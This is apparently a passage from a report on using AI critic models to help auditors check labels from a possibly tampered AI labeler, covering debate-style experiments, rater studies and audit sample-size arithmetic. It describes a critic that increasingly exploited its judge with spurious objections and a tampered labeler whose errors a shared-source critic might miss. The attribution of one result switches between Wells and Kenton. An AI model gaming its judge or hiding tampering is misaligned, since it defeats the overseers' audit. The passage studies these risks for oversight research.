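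Wells and colleagues (2026) obtained a less reassuring result from a similar design. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose during training, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Wells's model could already solve most of its easier problems before training, and the researchers had limited how long it could reason. Together, the results suggest that a critic can improve the model in training while making the judge's individual verdicts less reliable. That might be acceptable if the only goal is a better model, but it is a problem for an audit, which relies on those individual verdicts.

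Neither experiment tested human auditors, and both used mathematics problems, which have definite answers. Jain and colleagues tried something similar with people, showing one group of raters two complete arguments from the assistant, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. The second argument seems to have prevented the over-reliance that a single argument caused, but the raters did no better than they did unaided, perhaps because they ignored both arguments. They were significantly less accurate overall than the raters who saw only quotations and search results. The assistant gave no rebuttals, and the raters could search the web, which may have left little for an opposing argument to add.

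The conditions that Elasky and colleagues found for AI judges probably apply to people too. A developer can test a critic and the auditors on labels with known answers to check in advance whether the critic is better at recognising wrong answers. The critic should also come from a different source than the labeler, because a critic built on a tampered labeler could miss the same errors. Kenton's solver and critic shared weights without harm, but nobody had tampered with the model in that experiment.

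A critic costs little to run compared with the auditors' time, but it could make the audit larger by raising the false rejection rate. An auditor who reads an objection to every label will reject more of the sound ones. Suppose a critic raises the catch rate from 60% to 75%. If the false rejection rate stays at 10%, the audit needs about 19,200 labels instead of 32,400. If it rises to 20%, the audit needs about 47,600. The critic reduces the number of labels needed only if the false rejection rate stays below about 15%. If auditors recorded a first verdict before seeing the critic's objection, the developer could measure how the critic changes both rates.
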